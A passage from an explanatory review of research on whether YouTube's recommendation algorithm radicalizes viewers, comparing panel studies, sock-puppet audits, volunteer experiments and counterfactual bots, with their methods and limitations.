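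YouTube officials told Roose that in their internal tests, viewers of one extreme video got suggestions that were more moderate on average, but the officials declined to share the data.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist then at Penn State, asked how different the algorithm would have to have been to prevent Cain's radicalization. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, he argued that Molyneux was already popular and that it is hard to imagine any system, automated or human, that would have kept Cain from ever seeing him. Cain could then have watched Molyneux's videos in order of popularity and ended up in much the same place. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the case as proof, but it is a guess about one man and leaves out timing. Cain might have responded differently if he had first come across Molyneux a few years later, in better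 circumstances.

### The demand explanation

Munger had made the broader argument with Joseph Phillips in *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022), which proposes that an audience for far-right video already existed but had nothing to watch. YouTube made such videos cheap to produce. One person with a laptop can make an hour of political talk in about an hour and live on donations from a few devoted fans. The viewers were people, many of them young men, who had lost work and social ties and had long hours to fill. On this view, recommendations helped viewers find the videos but did not create the demand for them.

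Munger and Phillips compared view counts for 35 right-wing channels from a network that the researcher Becca Lewis had described, which they divided into Conservative, Alt-lite and Alt-right. Views of all three groups rose until 2016. From the middle of 2017, views of Alt-lite and Alt-right videos fell steeply, although those channels were uploading more than before, while views of Conservative videos grew or held steady. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had settled for far-right videos when nothing else was available, and left once conservatives they liked better arrived.

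The decline began about 18 months before YouTube's January 2019 announcement, so the policy announced then did not cause it. Other changes might have caused it, since YouTube adjusts its software many times a year. Horta Ribeiro, responding to an early draft, noted that YouTube had banned the Alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, and asked whether the bans explained the fall. Munger and Phillips offer their account only as a hypothesis that fits the trend.

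Horta Ribeiro's main objection was that demand cannot explain migration. He argued that if white supremacists had merely been waiting for suitable videos, they would not have started with milder ones. Munger and Phillips could answer that suitable videos did not exist yet, and the late growth of Alt-right uploads gives some support to that answer. Munger's comments on Cain are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the demand theory. He accepts that Cain did not start out as a xenophobe and describes him as a lonely young man who liked alternative internet culture when nearly all the political videos in that style came from the far right. If demand means only a wish for company and a certain kind of humor, then what the software recommended to such a person could matter a great deal.

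### Four years of desktop browsing

Records of what people opened, and what they had open just before, allow a more direct test. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a panel run by Nielsen, the audience measurement company. The panel covered 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer between January 2016 and December 2019, and recorded more than 21 million video views. Three of the four years came before YouTube's change.

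The researchers combined channel labels from Ledwich and Zaitsev and from Horta Ribeiro's team into six categories. "Far right" includes the Alt-right. "Anti-woke" consists mostly of the Intellectual Dark Web and channels opposed to social justice activism. About 20 percent of the videos were no longer available, so the researchers trained software to estimate their categories from what else people had watched around the same time. Bans therefore distort these figures less than they distort Munger and Phillips's.

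In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content. People who watched mainly far-right political videos made up 0.05 percent of users, and their number fell slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. Yet the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. As Munger and Phillips would expect, the audience did not grow, but the people who stayed watched more.

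Just before opening a far-right video, 41 percent of viewers had been on a website outside YouTube and 36 percent on another YouTube video. For mainstream left-wing videos, 40 percent came from another video, so arrivals from other videos were no more important for the far right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that only a fraction of far-right viewing could plausibly come from recommendations. However, they count only arrivals from another video as possible recommendations, and YouTube also recommends videos on its home page. Including the 8 percent who arrived from the home page raises the share that could come from recommendations to 44 percent. That figure is still uncertain because people can move from one video to the next without following a recommendation, and a viewer with several tabs open may wrongly appear to have come from outside YouTube.

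The researchers also reasoned that if recommendations pulled people toward extremes, far-right videos would be more common late in a viewing session. In sessions of 20 videos or more, these videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. This is good evidence against a rapid shift toward extremes in one evening, but Cain's account covers years.

Their month-by-month figures are more relevant to a slow change. On average, 2 percent of people whose political viewing was mainly anti-woke in one month had switched to mainly far-right viewing by the next, while 6 percent moved the other way. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to far-right ones. But if the 2 percent rate applied equally to everyone who remained in the anti-woke group, about a fifth would switch within a year. The true figure may be much lower, because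 the same few people could be going back and forth.

Viewers in the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. That fits the demand explanation, but people whom YouTube had introduced to such ideas would probably read about them elsewhere too. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot rule out the recommendation system as a cause. They could not see which suggested videos people had ignored, and the panel left out phones, which is how Cain used to play YouTube as he fell asleep.

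### A panel with the recommendations included

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded YouTube's recommendations in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They recruited 1,181 Americans from a larger survey, who agreed to install a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including its recommendations. The study ran from July 21 to December 31, 2020, entirely after YouTube's change.

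They used expert lists to define 322 "alternative" channels, including Joe Rogan's and much of the Alt-lite, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as white supremacist David Duke's. The earlier studies drew these categories differently. Molyneux is extremist here but only Alt-lite for Horta Ribeiro's team, so the video Cain started with would count as extreme in this study but as a milder starting point in theirs.

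Over the study period, 15 percent of participants watched an alternative channel and 6 percent watched an extremist one. About seven people, or 0.6 percent of participants, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist videos. Heavy viewers tended to be people who had expressed hostility toward women in a survey two years earlier, and most were already committed. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel supplied 85 percent of the views of extremist videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative videos was 93 percent. About half the views of either type came directly from outside YouTube.

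Chen and colleagues then gave the rabbit hole a precise definition, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
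| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One percent of participants reached an extremist video in a way that met all four conditions. This is the strongest evidence so far that YouTube's real, personalized recommendations seldom led newcomers to extremist channels in late 2020.

The rarity is partly due to the definition. The third and fourth conditions exclude subscribers because a subscription shows existing demand, but a person may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation. If Cain had subscribed to Molyneux in 2015, his later clicks on other extremist channels would not have qualified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people open to such videos may have found them through the algorithm before 2019, and they describe their figures as lower bounds.

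The abstract says that non-subscribers rarely see or follow recommendations to these channels, which is true of the average non-subscriber. As a group, though, people who subscribed to no extremist channel received 55 percent of all recommendations to extremist videos and accounted for 51 percent of the cases in which someone followed one, because they far outnumber subscribers.

The sample probably also missed some of the people most important to study. In the full survey, 33 percent of respondents had voted for Trump in 2016, compared with 19 percent of those who installed the extension, even after weighting. The extension also did not work on phones.

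### Viewers whose attitudes changed

These studies all measured what people watched or wrote. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, a study from March 2026, also asked participants what they believed. Sarmad Chandio and Rishab Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. Each participant rated their willingness to support illegal or violent action on two issues from a list that included abortion, immigration and vaccines. The researchers labeled 158 people "more extreme" because their scores had risen much more than average. They compared the 52 of these who had a usable YouTube history with 286 people whose attitudes had stayed about the same.

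The videos watched by the more extreme group contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language of grievance. The group's exposure to both fell during the year, however, which does not fit a pattern of steady radicalization. The channels it favored produced 40 percent more angry language than other channels. Most of the favored channels were news channels, and they included CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show. Earlier studies, which focused on fringe channels, may therefore have missed some kinds of radicalization.

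Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether creators lead their audiences or follow them. The central mechanism of Munger's supply and demand theory in *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) is audience measurement, since creators learn what people want from views and likes. The 2026 study used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. For the more extreme group, angry language in new videos helped predict angry language in what people watched about three days later, and the reverse was also true. For language about power and about outsiders, new videos helped predict what people watched, but not the reverse. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production was the dominant force for this group, which counts against a purely demand-led account.

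The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Six of the 24 tests were statistically significant, but the researchers reported the time lag that gave the best result for each, which makes chance findings more likely. News events could also have influenced both series, and anger peaked around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The score behind the "more extreme" label was the larger of two changes for each person, so random variation in the answers would push it upward. The researchers also had no record of which videos YouTube recommended, so they could not tell whether the 52 people had found the angrier channels themselves or followed a recommendation.

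## Tests with trained accounts and volunteers

Researchers can separate YouTube's suggestions from viewers' choices by controlling which videos get clicked. Some use trained accounts, often called sock puppets, which are accounts or browsers that first watch chosen videos so that YouTube personalizes their recommendations. Others ask volunteers to follow instructions on their own accounts. Both methods address the main weakness of Chaslot's crawl and of Ledwich and Zaitsev's, which was the lack of a viewing history. That weakness matters only to the extent that logged-out recommendations differ from personalized ones.

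### How much a viewing history changes

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, varied one feature of such tests at a time. Their trained accounts watched 32 videos, either popular ones or obscure ones on subjects such as the flat earth. Each account then opened an unrelated seed video and followed recommendations for ten steps. Accounts that differed in only one respect ran within seconds of each other, so that changes to the site would affect both. The researchers compared the recommended videos' popularity, subject matter and variety of channels.

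Logging in made no significant difference in this test. The logged-out browsers had watched the same 32 videos as the logged-in ones and kept the cookies that let YouTube recognize them, so the result suggests that YouTube personalizes about as much without a login. It doesn't show that a logged-out crawler without a history gets the same recommendations as a real viewer. The test also used only four crawls of each kind, too few to rule out modest differences.

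Deleting the watch history changed the recommendations. Accounts with a cleared history were recommended videos averaging 12.3 million views, compared with 8.5 million for accounts that kept it, and the videos' topics differed too. All of these accounts had watched popular videos, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a history of fringe videos would matter.

The choice of seed video generally had a larger effect than the 32 videos watched before it. Recommendations beside the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those ten steps later averaged 6 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Chaslot's French crawl, which collected most of its recommendations six clicks from the start, probably had a similar bias toward less popular videos. Watching only a tenth of each training video made no significant difference. The researchers say that following the last recommendation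 instead of the first made no significant difference either, but their figures show a small, significant difference in subject matter.

The German project DataSkop, coordinated by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, compared volunteers' recommendations before and after they logged out. About 5,000 people donated data in the summer of 2021. According to interface's *The Tree of Complexity*, a policy paper based on the donations, half of the first ten "Up next" videos for logged-in users came from channels they subscribed to or had already watched. Once they logged out, the recommendations appeared unrelated to those channels. Other parts of YouTube were much less personalized. Among people who donated data in the same hour, more than three quarters saw a top news playlist that was over 90 percent the same.

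Established news sources made up 68 percent of the "Up next" recommendations shown to logged-out users but only 32 percent of those shown to logged-in users. This is a serious problem for Ledwich and Zaitsev's main finding that YouTube favors mainstream channels. Logged-in users may have been shown more videos from their favorite channels, on subjects such as football or cooking, so the figures don't show that they got extremist videos instead. The volunteers were not a representative sample. They also logged out without clearing their cookies, but that would tend to make the two sets of recommendations more alike.

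The donations also show that an average can hide a group of heavily exposed users. Two channels that the magazine Der Spiegel had flagged made up only about 3 percent of the recommendations beside one starting video, which alleged long-term harm from mRNA vaccines. But interface also counted 25 videos about vaccine skepticism, esotericism and natural healing, and 273 of 3,506 users, or 8 percent, had at least three of them in their first ten recommendations.

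Visits to other websites may also affect YouTube's recommendations, because many sites carry Google's trackers. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) describes a preliminary test from March 2026 with 100 automated browsers that were not logged in. The browsers visited news articles over five days and then collected recommendations from YouTube's home page. In Chrome, which allowed tracking, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1. There was no such increase in Brave, which blocks trackers. A video debunking a false claim would also resemble it, so the result is at most a hint that tracking affects the news people see on YouTube.

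### Volunteers who followed fixed rules

In *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* (Brookings, 2022), Megan Brown and her colleagues studied recommendations on volunteers' own accounts, with their existing histories. They recruited 527 people in the fall of 2020 and assigned each a starting video and a rule, such as always clicking the third recommendation. Each person followed the rule for 20 steps while a browser extension recorded the suggestions. Because the volunteers couldn't choose which recommendations to click, any drift had to come from the recommendations themselves.

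The researchers scored videos from liberal to conservative by looking at which political forums on Reddit shared them, then trained software to estimate scores for videos that hadn't been shared there. Liberals and conservatives got slightly different recommendations, with much overlap. On average, the recommendations moved a little to the right, whatever the person's politics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software favored conservative videos or YouTube simply had more of them.

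Fourteen of the 527 volunteers, about 3 percent, ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole. Their recommendations had become more liberal or conservative than 95 percent of all those in the study and covered a narrow range. The share is small, but each volunteer made only 20 clicks in a single sitting. But the cutoff is relative to the other recommendations, so a video can pass it without promoting extremism such as white supremacy. When The Markup asked YouTube about the study, a spokesperson sent a link to a page about its recommendations.

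*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) reported on a larger sample of 1,639 people, also from the fall of 2020. Some followed fixed rules and others clicked whatever interested them most. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other participants only when they could choose for themselves. The 2022 paper had found a small gap between the recommendations liberals and conservatives received even under fixed rules, but the researchers now attribute the mild echo chamber mainly to users' behavior.

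They also found that recommendations closely followed the politics of the current video, and that the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. Chandio and colleagues had found the same emphasis on recent viewing. This emphasis may explain why "Up next" can be highly personalized in the DataSkop data yet show little partisan difference here. A list can include a viewer's favorite channels while its political slant depends mostly on what is playing. Brown and colleagues found no movement, on average, toward increasingly extreme videos, but their volunteers were a convenience sample and the test covered one session.

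### 100,000 trained accounts

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran a much larger test with trained accounts. Each of their 100,000 automated browsers watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all of one political leaning, which ranged from very left to very right across the browsers. The browsers were not signed in to Google but kept their cookies. They recorded the home page, then opened a video and followed "Up next" for 20 steps.

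The researchers estimated each video's slant from the politicians and other partisan figures followed by the Twitter users who had shared it:

slant = (right-wing accounts followed − left-wing accounts followed) ÷ total of both

If the sharers followed 15 right-wing accounts and 5 left-wing ones, the video would score (15 − 5) ÷ 20, or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos at +0.6 or above count as very right.

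The home page largely matched the videos used to train the accounts. The first recommendation was very right 65.5 percent of the time for accounts trained on very-right videos, and very left 58 percent of the time for those trained on very-left videos. As the very-right accounts followed "Up next", very-right videos became 37 percent more common among their recommendations. There was no such growth for the very-left accounts.

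The very-right videos barely became more extreme, with their average score rising from +0.77 to +0.79. That average had little room to rise because it includes only videos that scored between +0.6 and +1. The scores are also a rough guide to extremity because they are based on Twitter audiences. A white nationalist video and an ordinary Republican one could get similar scores if the people sharing them followed the same politicians.

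The researchers therefore also counted recommendations from 4,150 "problematic" channels, which earlier studies had put in categories such as Alt-right, QAnon and White Identitarian. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and about 36 percent of the accounts received at least one. Across the whole trail, the share was 1.4 percent for very-right accounts and not much lower, at 1.0 percent, for centrist ones. But the list also includes the categories Socialist, Religious Conservative and Anti-SJW. A recommendation from one of these channels is much weaker evidence of radicalization than one from a white supremacist channel.

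The published paper is more cautious than the preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), which took its title from Tufekci's essay. The preprint's abstract said YouTube directed users, especially on the right, to "increasingly radical content". In the published abstract, the researchers reported no meaningful increase in ideological extremity and, separately, growth in problematic channels. Chandio and colleagues still cited the preprint's stronger conclusion in 2024.

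### Counterfactual bots

None of these tests shows what viewers would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), tried to supply that comparison. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a Nielsen panel of American desktop users, choosing 93 who watched far-right channels and 32 who watched almost entirely centrist ones. For each person, the experiment worked as follows:

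1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, watches the next 60 videos from the person's history.
3. The other three watch 60 videos chosen only from recommendations. One always takes the top "Up next" video, another picks at random from the "Up next" list, and the last picks at random from the home page.
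4. The researchers score the channels for partisanship and subtract the average for each recommendation-following bot from the average for the control.

If the control averaged 0.15 and an "Up next" bot averaged 0.05, the difference would be 0.10. A positive difference means that the person's own viewing was more partisan than what YouTube's recommendations alone would have led to, while a negative one would mean that the recommendations led to more partisan viewing.

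The differences were positive under all three rules, small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In the researchers' statistical model, the starting gap was 0.029 for the top "Up next" video and 0.047 for the home page. Each far-right video in the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty would add 0.06 to 0.09, more than the starting gap. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, and a separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

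In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the "Up next" list after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the home page after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. Someone like Caleb Cain who lost interest in the far right would therefore keep seeing far-right videos on the home page for a while.

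This is the best available design for testing whether YouTube's current recommendations are more partisan than its viewers' habits. It is less able to isolate those viewers' preferences, because they had been using YouTube with its recommendations all along. If YouTube introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2018 and they still watched it in 2022, the calculation would count that viewing as their own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and recommendations influence each other, but subtracting the two averages cannot remove years of that influence from the result.

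The study also has practical limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, the histories came only from desktop computers, and about 20 percent of the videos had no partisanship score. The researchers restrict their conclusions to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Haroon's team reported that problematic recommendations increased along the trail, and Hosseinmardi's that recommendations had a moderating effect. Their tests differed in almost every respect:

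| | Haroon and colleagues | Hosseinmardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Browser with cookies, not signed in | Signed-in account |
| Viewing before the test | 100 videos of one political leaning | 60 videos from a real person's history |
| Rule for clicking | "Up next" for 20 steps | Top "Up next", random "Up next" or random home-page video for 60 steps |
| Measure | Slant of each video, and share of recommendations from listed channels | Average partisanship of the channels watched |
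| Baseline | Start of the same trail | What the real person watched next |

The baseline matters most, because two correct comparisons can give different impressions of the same recommendations. Suppose that problematic channels make up 10 percent of a man's viewing, and that their share of his recommendations rises from 1.2 percent to 2.5 percent over ten videos. Haroon's comparison with the earlier recommendations shows that the man's exposure has doubled, while Hosseinmardi's comparison with his own choices shows that the recommendations are still far milder.

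The measures also detect different things. A handful of conspiracy videos would increase Haroon's count but might hardly affect an average over 60 videos, especially if left-wing and right-wing videos canceled each other out. Hosseinmardi's result for centrists therefore doesn't rule out occasional recommendations of extreme channels.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that accounts trained on a single ideology watch a narrower range of videos than any real user does. In a smaller test, Haroon and colleagues had about thirty accounts watch a mixture of very-left, centrist and very-right videos. Those accounts still got mostly right-leaning home pages and a growing share of problematic channels. Neither team's bots clicked like real viewers, who might ignore 19 dull suggestions and pick the one that looks outrageous.

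### Changing the recommendations and measuring opinions

A recommendation can only radicalize people if it affects what they believe. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether recommendations do so in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They ran four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

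In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got two suggestions that agreed with the previous video and two that opposed it, while others got three that agreed and one that opposed. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions on the issue about a week before and immediately after.

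The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. Opinions hardly moved. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 toward the conservative end of a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment gave people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect, although the sequence's political slant, liberal or conservative, did influence moderates.

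These results count against the idea that a slanted list quickly changes most viewers' minds. They are also somewhat relevant to YouTube before 2019, because the researchers deliberately made the recommendations more one-sided than the site's own. But the experiments could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.005 per session would have gone unnoticed, and if it lasted and accumulated over 50 sessions, it would move someone a quarter of the way along the scale. A single sitting can't show whether such an effect would accumulate or fade within days. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure or among a small, susceptible group.

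The topics were also fairly safe. The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons, and many people already have firm opinions about gun control. A 23-minute experiment could not reproduce Cain's years of viewing.

### A return to logged-out crawling in France

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues studied YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Their bots opened YouTube's French news section in a fresh browser without an account, cookies or viewing history, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose four more. The bots collected 1.31 million recommendations over 12,000 sessions between January and April 2022.

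Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of established news outlets fell by 28.6 percent, while those of politicians and other creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5 percent. Among politicians' channels, the researchers counted 444,116 recommendations for the far left, 150,927 for the far right, and only 643 for the center. These totals are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports about 303,000 recommendations for all YouTube-native creators, including politicians. The statistical models list about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, and the center is almost absent by either count.

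That imbalance was already present at the first step and grew only slightly, so it is not evidence of a radicalization pathway. The labels also depend on the politician's party, not the video's content. The far-left group includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate who had done well in Chaslot's 2017 crawl. A centrist interviewed on a television channel would count as television. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether YouTube amplified the extremes or reflected what was available, which is the same baseline problem Chaslot had.

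Figeac and colleagues argue that default recommendations are worth studying in their own right because they show how YouTube ranks political content before it has any information about a viewer. A logged-out crawl is a reasonable way to study this, but it does not show what French voters with a viewing history saw during the campaign.

### The data that outsiders lack

YouTube could answer many of these questions with its own records. They show which recommendations each viewer got, which ones they ignored and what they watched over the following years, including on phones. The company can also change the recommendations for a random group of real users and compare them with everyone else. Outsiders have to imitate such an experiment with bots or a replica of the site.

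Data on how exposure is distributed across users would be especially useful. In 2021, YouTube set a goal of keeping views of borderline content that came from recommendations below 0.5 percent of all views. As interface points out, even a share that small could be a serious problem if a few people accounted for most of those views.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. None of the studies described here, including those published in 2026, used YouTube data obtained this way, though other researchers may have requested it. The studies relied on bots, browser extensions, donated data and commercial panels. Because the law focuses on risks in the EU, it is poorly suited to obtaining data on American viewers, the subject of most of this research.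 Internal data could settle what the software did in 2016 only if YouTube has kept detailed records from that time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that, as far as they know, recreating the site as it was before 2019 is impossible.
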